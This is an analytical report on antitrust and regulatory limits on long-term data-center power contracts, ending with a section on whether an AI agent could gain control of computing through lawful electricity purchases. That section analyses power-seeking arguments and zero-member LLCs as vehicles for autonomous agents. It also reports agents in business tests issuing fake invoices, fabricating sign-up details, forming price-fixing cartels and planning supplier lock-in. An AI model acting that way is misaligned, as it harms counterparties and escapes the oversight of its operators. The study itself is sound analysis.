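*Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961) is the leading US Supreme Court case on long supply contracts. A Florida utility had agreed to buy from one supplier, for 20 years, all the coal for new units at one of its power stations. The supplier refused to deliver and argued that the contract was illegal because it shut out other coal companies.

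The Court told judges to identify the product and the area where buyers can realistically turn for supply, then decide whether the contract closes off a substantial share of competition there. The lower courts had looked only at Florida, but the Supreme Court counted all the Appalachian coal producers that could have served the utility, which put the contract's share below 1%. It upheld the contract and saw value in a utility having an assured fuel supply. A 15- or 20-year term therefore doesn't by itself make a power contract unlawful. Later courts have seldom objected to exclusive contracts that close off less than 30 or 40% of a market.

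The companies shut out in that case were rival sellers, while in the data center problem they would be rival buyers. The Court applied Section 3 of the Clayton Act, which covers sales made on condition that the buyer not deal with the seller's competitors. It doesn't cover a generator's promise not to sell to the buyer's competitors, so a challenge to that promise would have to use the Sherman Act. A court would probably still want to know what share of supply is involved.

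The technology companies' contracts cover about 6% of PJM's capacity, and the existing nuclear output they cover is 27% of the merchant nuclear total. Even the larger figure, which combines four competing companies and includes power they will use themselves, is below the level that usually worries courts.

#### Bidding too much for an input

In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), Ross-Simmons, a sawmill that had closed, accused its competitor Weyerhaeuser of bidding up the price of alder logs to drive it out of business. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the alder logs in its part of the Pacific Northwest. The jury's award to Ross-Simmons came to about $79 million after tripling, which antitrust law allows.

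The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict. It held that a rival must prove both that the high bids pushed the buyer's costs above its revenue from the products it made with the input, and that the buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering those losses once its rivals were gone. The Court set a strict test because companies have many honest reasons to bid high, and higher bids often lead sellers to produce more.

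A data center could pass the cost test while overspending on electricity. In the earlier example, the company earns $20 billion a year from 2,000 MW of computers. By the Foxconn chairman's figures, its hardware loses about $16 billion in value over that year, and it spends $1.4 billion on power. Leaving aside its other costs, it could pay nearly three times as much for power without losing money. It could also keep the 1,600 MW idle and still make a profit. A rule designed for sawmills, which spend much of their money on logs, therefore gives little protection where the contested input is a small share of costs.

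Weyerhaeuser expected to benefit from cheaper logs after its rivals closed. The Court noted, though it didn't need to decide such a case, that a buyer that competes with the same companies when buying and selling might instead recover its losses by charging more for its product. This fits hyperscalers better, because they compete for both power and computing customers.

#### Europe's approach to long electricity contracts

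The European Commission examined long-term electricity contracts in a case involving EDF, France's dominant electricity supplier. EDF had largely exclusive long-term contracts with big industrial customers. The Commission was concerned that these left too few customers for other suppliers, and that EDF's limits on resale kept power from being traded. In 2010 it made EDF's promises to address these concerns legally binding for ten years, without formally finding that EDF had broken the law.

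EDF agreed to let an average of 65% of the electricity in these contracts return to the market each year. It also limited new contracts to five years, let customers buy from a second supplier, and dropped the restrictions on resale. The Kentucky and Utah data center contracts last much longer than five years and restrict resale. But the Commission acted because EDF was dominant, and most of the American sellers and buyers are not. Google's contract for up to half the power from Finland's Loviisa plant comes under European law, so the Commission could consider how much of the region's power it commits and for how long.

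### What FERC's market-power screens leave out

Federal regulation of electricity doesn't replace antitrust law. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled against a utility that had refused to sell or deliver wholesale power to towns that wanted to run their own systems. FERC also checks for market power, but it designed those checks for sellers.

A company that wants to sell wholesale power at market prices normally has to pass two FERC screens. FERC checks whether the region could meet its peak demand without that seller, and whether the seller has 20% or more of the available supply in any season. A company that fails either screen can still present evidence that it lacks market power.

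Both screens focus on power that the seller hasn't committed, so a long contract can make a seller appear to have less market power. Suppose a generator has 3,000 MW uncommitted in a market with 12,000 MW, which is 25%. If it sells 1,000 MW to a data center under a 20-year contract, it has 2,000 of the remaining 11,000 MW, or 18%, and passes. The screens don't apply to the data center if it only consumes the power. In that case the 1,000 MW isn't counted for either company, although the data center controls it for 20 years.

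A hyperscaler that also sells electricity is subject to the screens. A Google subsidiary has had permission to sell at market prices since 2010, and power that such a company controls under long-term purchases counts toward its total. But since 2019 FERC has generally not required the screens in markets such as PJM, where it relies instead on the market monitor and on limits to sellers' offers.

PJM's rule on buyers with market power is meant to stop them from subsidizing power plants to push the capacity price down. It doesn't address a data center company trying to hurt rivals, because that company would want the price to go up. FERC's ban on market manipulation also covers buyers, but it requires fraud or deception, and an openly signed contract normally involves neither.

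### Three invented buyers

Suppose three companies each contract for 3,000 MW in PJM, or 2% of its capacity. Company A uses all of it. Company B uses 1,000 MW and keeps 2,000 MW off the market. Company C uses all 3,000 MW but makes its suppliers, nuclear owners with 12,000 MW in total, promise not to serve any other data center.

The table applies Krattenmaker and Salop's formulas, first with all of PJM's capacity as the market and then with the roughly 25,000 MW of merchant nuclear capacity. For C, it counts the 9,000 MW that the promise covers but C doesn't use.

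| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net foreclosure, all PJM capacity | 0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Rise in rivals' costs | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Net foreclosure, merchant nuclear | 0% | 8.3% | 41% |
| Rise in rivals' costs | 0% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

Company A is almost certainly safe from an exclusion claim. Krattenmaker and Salop, who favored wider use of such claims than many economists did, knew of no court that had condemned a purchase just because the buyer used the goods and others couldn't have them. Most of the nuclear contracts technology companies have announced appear to be purchases of this kind, since the buyers are building data centers quickly and the plants deliver to the grid.

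Company B would have a harder time justifying its conduct. In a market as tight as PJM's, 2,000 MW could move the price more than the formula suggests. But even if hoarding raised the capacity price from $325 to $555, the price PJM's auction would have reached without its cap, running a 1 GW data center would cost only about 1% more. B would also pass the cost test in *Weyerhaeuser* as long as its computing business made money.

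The main danger for B is evidence that it intended to shut rivals out, such as an email about keeping the power from a competitor, although a court would still want proof that B had a realistic chance of gaining a monopoly. Forecasts showing that B expected to need the power would help it, as Alcoa's growth helped Alcoa. B would also find it hard to keep the power idle if the plant stayed connected to the grid.

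Company C takes the greatest legal risk, even though it wastes no electricity. The promise closes off 41% of what rivals could have bought if the market is merchant nuclear power, which is enough for a court to take seriously, but only 6% if the market is all power in PJM. C would argue for the wider market and would probably win that argument unless the rival could show that it needed these particular plants, for example because they had the only grid connections ready in time.

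C would also have to explain the purpose of the promise. Reserving the output of one plant can be part of a legitimate purchase. The Utah contract does this, and Williams can still build plants for other data centers. A promise that covers power C isn't buying is much harder to justify. If C and another hyperscaler agreed to demand such promises, a court could find the agreement illegal without studying the market in detail, as courts often do when competitors collude.

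Even a strong case might come too late for the rival. The government sued Alcoa in April 1937, and Hand's court did not rule until March 1945. A judge can block a contract much sooner with a preliminary injunction, but the rival would need convincing evidence early, and it may never have seen the contract.

### Inquiries so far

The prominent official disputes over data centers' electricity have mostly concerned household bills and the conduct of utilities. Law360's *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval* reports that Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel asked state regulators to reconsider a utility's plan to serve a 1 GW Google data center and sought stronger protection for other customers. *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026) describes a report, co-written by Senator Elizabeth Warren, that accused technology companies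 of misleading the public about their projects' costs and benefits.

One dispute does involve an accusation of monopoly, but against a utility. Howland (2026) reported in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused ComEd, Exelon's utility in northern Illinois, of using monopoly power to quash an agreement for a data center. A utility is the more obvious place to look for a bottleneck, because a developer can't choose another company's wires.

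The Justice Department also investigated a merger between two large electricity companies, NextEra and Dominion. It closed the investigation in November 2026, after the companies promised to let New England's market monitor investigate proposed plant closures (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ closes NextEra-Dominion antitrust probe as state hearings continue*). A similar condition could help with power contracts that take an existing plant off the grid.

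Britain's competition authority has investigated cloud computing, the market where customers would feel the effects if rivals were shut out, and concluded that competition there was not working well. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft would face further investigation. None of these investigations is an antitrust inquiry into a hyperscaler's power contracts. Such an inquiry could be under way without public knowledge, because competition agencies often keep the early stages confidential.

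## When public authorities can override a power contract

The government waited nearly eight years for its antitrust ruling against Alcoa, and a court that struck down an exclusive power contract today could also act too late to save the excluded rival. Energy officials can act much faster, sometimes within a day, and don't have to prove harm to competition. Some can change a contract's price or terms, while others can redirect electricity or switch off a data center without changing the contract.

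### FERC and wholesale contracts

Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC sets a new rate or term for wholesale power or interstate transmission if it finds the existing one unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. It can act on a complaint or on its own initiative.

The Mobile–Sierra presumption, named after two 1956 Supreme Court decisions, requires FERC to assume that the rates in a freely negotiated wholesale power contract are just and reasonable. FERC can override those rates only if they seriously harm the public interest, not merely because the price turned out badly for one side. The Court's examples were rates that might leave a utility unable to keep serving its customers, that put an excessive burden on other consumers, or that are unduly discriminatory.

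The Court has since extended the presumption in ways that would hurt a rival's case. In *Morgan Stanley v. Snohomish County* (2008), buyers tried to escape expensive contracts signed during the western power crisis of 2000 and 2001. The Court held that the presumption protects high prices as well as low ones. In *NRG v. Maine Public Utilities Commission* (2010), it held that the presumption also applies when an outsider brings the challenge. A start-up that complained to FERC about a hyperscaler's wholesale contract would therefore have to show serious harm to the public, not just to itself.

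Even a very high price can pass this test. The utility PNM sold power on the western spot market for more than $1,000 per MWh, above a "soft" price cap. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FERC had to apply Mobile–Sierra to such sales. Traders Union's *FERC revises PJM transmission order, backs PNM price-cap review* reports that FERC did so and found no basis for further action.

Many data center deals are outside this authority. Talen's contract with Amazon is a retail sale, so FERC can't change its price. A virtual PPA delivers no electricity to the buyer and is probably outside FERC's authority too.

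FERC has much more influence over how the power reaches the data center. PJM's tariff sets the delivery terms for everyone, and Mobile–Sierra doesn't normally protect them. FERC could therefore make colocated data centers pay for frequency regulation and black-start service, and in June 2026 it could order six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. At Susquehanna, FERC blocked a larger direct connection, but Talen could still sell Amazon the power through the grid.

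### Emergency orders from the Energy Secretary

Section 202(c) of the same law lets the Secretary of Energy order a plant to run or a company to deliver power. The Secretary can do this during any war in which the United States is engaged. At other times, the Secretary must first determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, plants, lines or fuel, or some other cause.

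Secretary Chris Wright has used this power seven times in a row to keep available the two Eddystone units that Constellation had planned to close in May 2025. Each order lasts about 90 days. The latest, announced on November 20 in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic* (2026), runs until February 18, 2027.

The units have mostly stood by as reserves. They generated 27,239 MWh between August 2025 and March 2026, equal to about 36 hours at full power, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-40* (2026), the August order. Constellation can recover its costs through electricity rates, and Reinhart, McGovern and colleagues note that in August 2025 FERC approved PJM's plan for dividing those costs. The orders also happened to help Microsoft, because they left the units' capacity rights unused, and Constellation then got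 permission to transfer those rights to Crane.

A federal appeals court has now narrowed this power in a case about the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was also about to close when the department ordered it to stay open. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), decided on September 11, the D.C. Circuit held that section 202(c) covers only a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department itself rather than the states. The judges reasoned that Congress had left power supply planning to states and utilities and had meant the emergency power as a last resort. Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*, reported that the vote was 3–0.

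The Eddystone orders may be easier to defend than the Campbell orders. PJM supported the first Eddystone order and has since failed to buy enough capacity, whereas Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan to replace Campbell. But the court also described section 202(c) as a tool for short-term crises such as blackouts. Seven orders in a row look more like long-term planning, especially since the August order relied partly on forecasts for 2030.

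The Energy Department has asked the full court to rehear the Michigan case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* describes a similar request from a group of states led by West Virginia. The states argue that the judges limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid."

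As written, section 202(c) is broad enough to let the Secretary of Energy order a plant with a private customer to supply the grid instead. No Secretary is known to have used it to divert power contracted to a hyperscaler, and after the Michigan ruling the department would need to point to an immediate danger that the state and PJM couldn't handle. The law also allows temporary connections between facilities, so an order could in principle cover a plant that is off the grid, but nobody could build a large new line to it within 90 days.

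Shorter orders have come closer to affecting data centers directly. On September 1, 2026, the Department of Energy granted a same-day request from PJM for emergency authority. *Order No. 202-26-41* (2026) let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort, at or just before the most severe level of grid emergency. The order lasted a week, and PJM had received similar authority in July. The department's summary doesn't mention data centers, but data centers own some of the largest backup generators. When a data center runs on its own generators, it leaves more grid power for other customers, and its power contract stays in force.

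### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further, with a law that provides for disconnecting data centers. Senate Bill 6 took effect on June 20, 2025, and applies to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. According to the law firm Balch & Bingham (2025), the law treats any customer with a peak demand of 75 MW or more as a large load. The state's Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold.

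When ERCOT runs so short of power that it orders utilities to cut off customers, new data centers must share in the cuts. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* says the rule applies to non-critical customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025. The utility must coordinate the cut with the customer as far as it can. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, the rule is meant to protect homes from outages by making large loads share them.

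Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), ERCOT can also tell the local utility to make a data center either run its backup generators or cut its demand. ERCOT must first use nearly all the emergency services it can buy in the market. A separate voluntary program pays large customers to reduce their use.

No disconnection under the law appears to have been reported so far. The mandatory cuts apply only to data centers connected after the end of 2025, so in a severe shortage a company's older site might keep running while a rival's newer one loses power.

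The law also requires a review when a data center wants to connect directly to an existing power plant. The plant's owner notifies ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or attach conditions. If operators can raise the plant's output when needed, as they can with a gas plant, either the owner must provide full replacement capacity or the data center must shut down completely before an expected emergency. A buyer therefore couldn't keep such a plant's output from the grid when other customers needed it most.

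However, Pillsbury notes that the deal is approved automatically if the commission doesn't respond in time. The review covers only existing plants, so a company can avoid it by building a new plant for its data center.

### Keeping the contract while the computers are off

A buyer with a virtual PPA could even make money while its data center is disconnected. Suppose it has a 500 MW contract at $80 per MWh, and the market price reaches $2,000 in an emergency. If the contracted plant is running at full output, its owner owes the buyer:

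($2,000 − $80) × 500 = $960,000 an hour

The data center is off, so the buyer has no electricity bill to subtract from the payment. By the Foxconn chairman's figures, its idle hardware loses about $450,000 of value an hour, less than half the payment. The Texas law also helps keep the price up, because ERCOT has to count the data center's forced reduction as a disconnection when it adjusts prices. But if the contracted plant has failed, the volume is zero and the buyer gets nothing. The payment also doesn't help customers who needed the computers that day.

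Other contracts would leave the buyer in a different position:

| Supply arrangement | Can officials cut off the data center's power? | What happens to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual PPA, with power from the grid | Yes | It still pays when the market price is above the strike price and the plant is running |
| Retail contract delivered through the grid | Yes | It continues, and its terms decide whether the buyer pays for power it can't take |
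| Direct connection to an existing gas plant in Texas | Yes, unless the owner provides replacement capacity | It continues |
| New plant with no grid connection | Not easily | It continues, and so does the power |

The buyer with the most exclusive supply is therefore also the hardest to switch off.

Emergency powers do little to help competitors. When a utility disconnects a data center, the power goes to customers who are still connected, and a competitor's new data center would probably be disconnected too. Once the shortage ends, the contract holder gets its supply back. To weaken a chokepoint, officials would have to give rivals a lasting way to get power, such as faster grid connections or more power plants.

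### State and local approval

A state utility commission can block a deal before it starts if the seller is a regulated utility. It typically asks whether the contract is fair to the utility's other customers. Commissions have imposed conditions more often than they have refused deals. For example, the Texas commission set conditions for Meta's gas plant, and the Ohio commission required minimum payments from data centers.

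States have less control over merchant generators. Where customers can choose their supplier, as in Pennsylvania, a company such as Talen can sell to a data center without asking the state to approve the price. States also can't reset wholesale prices. Maryland guaranteed a new plant a different price from the one in PJM's auction, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck that down in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016). But states still decide which plants companies may build, expand or close, as the D.C. Circuit emphasized in the Michigan case.

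Local governments usually decide on zoning, so they can refuse to let a data center be built. Residents often object to noise, water use or the loss of farmland. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data center reportedly linked to Amazon. The developer continued with a site outside the city, and that December Arizona's utility commission approved a power contract for the project.

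A local refusal doesn't cancel the power contract either. If the contract is for one site, the buyer may owe money for electricity it has nowhere to use. A refusal by a single Pennsylvania town is less of a risk for Amazon, because it can use Talen's power at its other sites in the state.

### Buying new supply at data centers' expense

Public authorities can also weaken a chokepoint by adding supply. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed on principles for getting new power plants built. PJM then designed a one-time purchase to fill the 6,831 MW shortfall from its latest auction. It would offer new resources contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, about the price that auction would have reached without its cap. At that price, filling the whole gap would cost:

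6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days = $1.38 billion a year

Over 15 years, that comes to almost $21 billion. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* (2026) says that PJM would rank offers by how soon they could deliver and how little they would cost.

PJM would subtract private deals from its target to avoid buying the same capacity twice. Its board's July decision, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), lists the deductions as signed contracts for new supply, approved new utility plants, and data centers' commitments to cut their power use. A hyperscaler that paid for a new plant would therefore reduce the public purchase, while one that bought only existing nuclear output presumably would not.

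PJM planned to start taking offers for its reliability backstop procurement on September 30. The day before, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* (2026) lists FERC's concerns as how to divide the costs, what happens when a transmission owner leaves PJM, and how much collateral electricity suppliers must post. FERC encouraged PJM to file a revised plan instead of waiting for hearings on these points. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

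PJM filed its revised reliability backstop proposal on October 29. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would run from March 1 to 28, 2027, with results on May 10. PJM would divide the costs among areas according to how much their large loads grow between summer 2026 and the 2028/2029 delivery year. A supplier that left PJM would still owe its share. PJM also dropped an exemption for some municipal utilities and cooperatives.

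As of early December, PJM had bought nothing under the plan, and it may not buy much. If lower forecasts cut the target to 630 MW, the purchase would cost about $128 million a year at the maximum price.

PJM also can't bill a data center directly. It charges the companies that supply retail customers, and states decide how regulated utilities pass the cost on. When PJM first filed the plan, it said the plan's success depended on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts, Howland reported. If a state didn't act, households could end up paying for plants that data centers needed.

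The purchase could help a newcomer that can't sign a 15-year contract of its own, because PJM would secure capacity for the whole region. But it wouldn't give the newcomer a grid connection. New plants may also open late, because the wait for large gas turbines is about four years.

### Whether governments would use these powers against AI companies

Officials who want AI to grow may prefer to protect these deals. In the August order on Eddystone, Wright cited demand from AI data centers as a reason to keep old plants open. In an April 2026 settlement, Pennsylvania allowed the owners of the Keystone and Conemaugh coal plants to keep running them past their planned 2028 end date, partly because of expected data center growth. Federal loans are also helping to pay for the Crane restart and may help pay for Constellation's uprates.

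The same governments are less willing to protect data centers from the cost. In October, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the plants and lines they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). Those charges would pose little threat to a hyperscaler. At the maximum price in PJM's plan, capacity for a 500 MW data center would cost about $101 million a year, less than 3% of its hardware's annual depreciation.

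A government can support AI without supporting one company's control over it. If it wants as many data centers as possible, it has a good reason to act against a buyer that leaves power idle or keeps a rival from connecting. It has much less reason to interfere with a buyer that uses all the power it has contracted for, even if competitors can't get enough. Officials might be more lenient with a company they considered vital to national security, though no power contract is known to have been treated leniently for that reason.

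Officials would find it hardest to protect data centers during a long blackout, when keeping them running could leave homes without heat or air conditioning. Texas already requires new data centers to share in the outages.

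## Whether an AI agent could lawfully gain control of computing this way

The owner of a power plant cares mainly about whether a buyer can pay, not why it wants the electricity. An AI agent acting through a company might therefore secure power in the same way as a hyperscaler. The argument that this could give it control of computing has four steps:

1. An agent with almost any goal could pursue it better with more computing.
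2. Computing needs electricity.
3. A buyer with enough money can secure electricity through lawful contracts.
4. An agent could therefore gain control of computing without lying, stealing or using force, and rules against those acts wouldn't stop it.

The earlier steps don't fully support the conclusion. An agent with enough electricity for its own computers hasn't stopped anyone else from running theirs. To stop rivals, it would have to hold something they couldn't replace in time and refuse to let them have it.

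### Whether an agent would want that much computing

The first step is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for so many goals that most capable agents would seek them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as its most prominent advocates. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Bostrom's list of such things includes self-preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In an extreme example from *Institutional AI* (2026), even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. Such an agent would presumably want computers most of all.

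Joe Carlsmith (2021) built a longer argument on this idea. He expects companies to have strong incentives to build powerful agents, and thinks agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use. Some of those agents would then seek power over people, and in the worst case humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this kind of argument confuses what would help an agent with what the agent would do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that many people want some money or influence, but very few want to rule the world. An argument that AI agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that they would seek power to that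 extreme degree, and he finds that neither the usual examples of badly trained AI systems nor the mathematical theorems show this.

Buying electricity lawfully avoids part of Thorstad's objection. An agent with ordinary scruples might refuse to rob a bank but still sign a power contract, as companies routinely do. But his point about degree still applies. Wanting 1,000 MW to run more computers is a modest aim compared with keeping everyone else from running theirs, and an agent that cared about other people would have a reason not to shut them out.

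Tarsney defends a limited version of the idea with a mathematical model. In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, always choosing the branch with the highest expected value by its own standards. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney assigns values to the final outcomes at random, favoring none in advance. A goal is convergent if most agents with values assigned this way would pursue it.

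In this model, if one choice keeps open every future that another does, and more, no agent does worse by taking the first choice and many do better. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of choices. When each choice closes off futures that the other keeps open, an observer often can't predict which an agent will take without knowing its goals.

A 15-year power contract gives an AI agent electricity but limits its other options, because it commits money that could have gone to chips, research or rented computers. The payments continue even if the agent stops needing the power. For most goals, renting computers from a cloud company would be quicker and leave the agent more options. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but a buyer with 1% of one region's electricity is far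 from having that much power.

According to Tarsney, Gallow (2024) accepts even less, agreeing that some convergent goals exist but doubting that power is one of them. Present evidence makes it reasonable to expect that many agents would want more computing, but not that they would buy up electricity to get it.

### Who would sign the contract

An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't sign a power contract in its own name. The simplest solution is for a company to sign. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in business, signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and then gave an agent called Mona authority to run it. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona, which used Google's Gemini model, set up the café's electricity and internet.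 An agent has therefore already arranged a power supply, though a very small one and for a business backed by people.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an agent could manage without those people. *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), his first essay on the subject, considered "independently wealthy software" that held its own money and ran a business. The technique uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. One person forms the LLC and writes an operating agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions. That person then leaves, and the company has no members.

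The agreement is the essential part. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, reasons that if a contract can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm, software can exercise many of the private rights of a legal person. The LLC would own the property and sign the contracts, and the software would decide what the LLC did. His later *In the Company of Robots* (2021) says that any existing person or company could set this up under current law, however simple the software.

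Critics expect courts to find a way to stop it. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) answers three of their reasons: that the idea is too far outside legal experience, that judges will fear a robot takeover, and that the law exists to promote human rights. In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) also argues that requiring a human member would change little. A contract could forbid that person to alter the company's rules, and a company whose thousands of members can act only unanimously is under hardly more human control than one with no members. One permissive state would be enough, because other states generally let the law of a company's home state govern its internal affairs.

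Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the agent may still have trouble buying power. A generator has to decide whether to sell to such a company long before any judge rules on it. If a court later refused to recognize the company, the generator could be left with a 15-year contract and nobody to pay for the power. The generator's lawyers would probably ask for a human-run company to guarantee the payments, and that company would then want a say in how the agent spent the money.

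Several states have passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth state with such a law, although The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026.

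These laws may not affect Bayern's technique. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for artificial intelligence, but in Bayern's arrangement the LLC is the legal person. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the legislative history in Idaho and Utah shows that lawmakers worried about diluting human rights. They don't seem to have had companies in mind.

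Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* describes an Ohio bill that, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business. Fox News describes similar limits in a Missouri bill. The Ohio sponsor, Representative Claggett, told Route Fifty, in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), that courts should hold responsible the person who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind." Even a strict law of this kind would probably let an agent advise a human executive who signs the contract.

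### Who would give it credit

Suppose an agent's company wants 1,000 MW around the clock at $70 per MWh:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $70 = $613 million a year

$613 million × 15 years = $9.2 billion

The seller wouldn't ask for all of that in advance, but it would want security. Under the Kentucky contract's terms, the company would have to post about $100 million for the energy alone and could lose its supply soon after missing a payment, so it would need a steady income as well as a large deposit.

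At $47 billion, the Foxconn chairman's figure, the data center would cost five times as much as 15 years of its electricity. The agent would need about 250,000 chips, land, local permission to build, and a power plant owner willing to sell to an unknown company when hyperscalers want the same power. It would also have to wait about two years for PJM's connection studies, or about four for a large gas turbine.

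That is a long time for an AI agent. Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, by the end of November. A company could keep operating when its AI model was replaced, but each new model would have to continue the plan, and whoever installed it could choose one that wouldn't.

After all this, the agent would hold less than 1% of PJM's capacity. Matching the 9,144 MW that technology companies have contracted from nuclear plants there would cost it about $5.6 billion a year. Holding 30% of the region's capacity, around the level at which courts begin to treat exclusive contracts as a possible antitrust problem, would cost about $28 billion a year, excluding chips.

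An agent could try to earn the money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the benchmark's September 2026 rankings, finished with an average of $15,515. At that rate, it would need the profits of more than 40,000 machines to pay for 1,000 MW.

Outside investors could provide the money much faster, but those who put billions into a company usually want board seats and the right to replace its management. An agent that accepted these terms would get its electricity but give up full control of it.

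### How agents have done in business

In tests with real money, AI agents have so far struggled to run even very small businesses. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Mona's café had taken in $5,700 by May 2026 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup but also on purchases such as 3,000 rubber gloves. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour test in which an agent given an existing phone app and $350 earned no new revenue.

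The best recent evidence is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which tested whether agents could come up with their own businesses and run them at a profit. All 15 businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and its own website. In total, they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

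| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

How each model handled paperwork matters more here than its losses. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. An agent that won't accept a website's terms is unlikely to commit a company to 15 years of payments. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date on a sign-up form, while Fable 5.2 refused to. Rules against lying would therefore have constrained these three models quite differently.

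Some agents became dishonest when they couldn't make money. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300 and a computer for 72 hours and told it to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the researchers immediately voided the invoices.

Agents have also been willing to enter contracts without checking whether they were legal. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic (2025) used newer models and added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. An employee proposed locking in a price for onions to be bought in January, with the two sides settling the difference from the market price. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Virtual PPAs settle the same way and are common for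 electricity, so an agent would need to know each market's law as well as whether a deal looks sensible.

That test also suggests that one AI system may be a weak check on another. The AI chief executive approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this partly to both agents using the same underlying model. The shop did much better overall in the second phase, which Anthropic credits to procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent had to check with a person before paying for purchases.

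The holder of a power contract must also keep track of its terms for years. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Better record-keeping could solve much of this problem, so forgetfulness is a weaker reason for doubt than the lack of credit.

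#### Simulated competition

Agents have been more successful in simulations, and some have tried to make competitors dependent on them. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." The model came up with this small version of the chokepoint strategy while trying to make money. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

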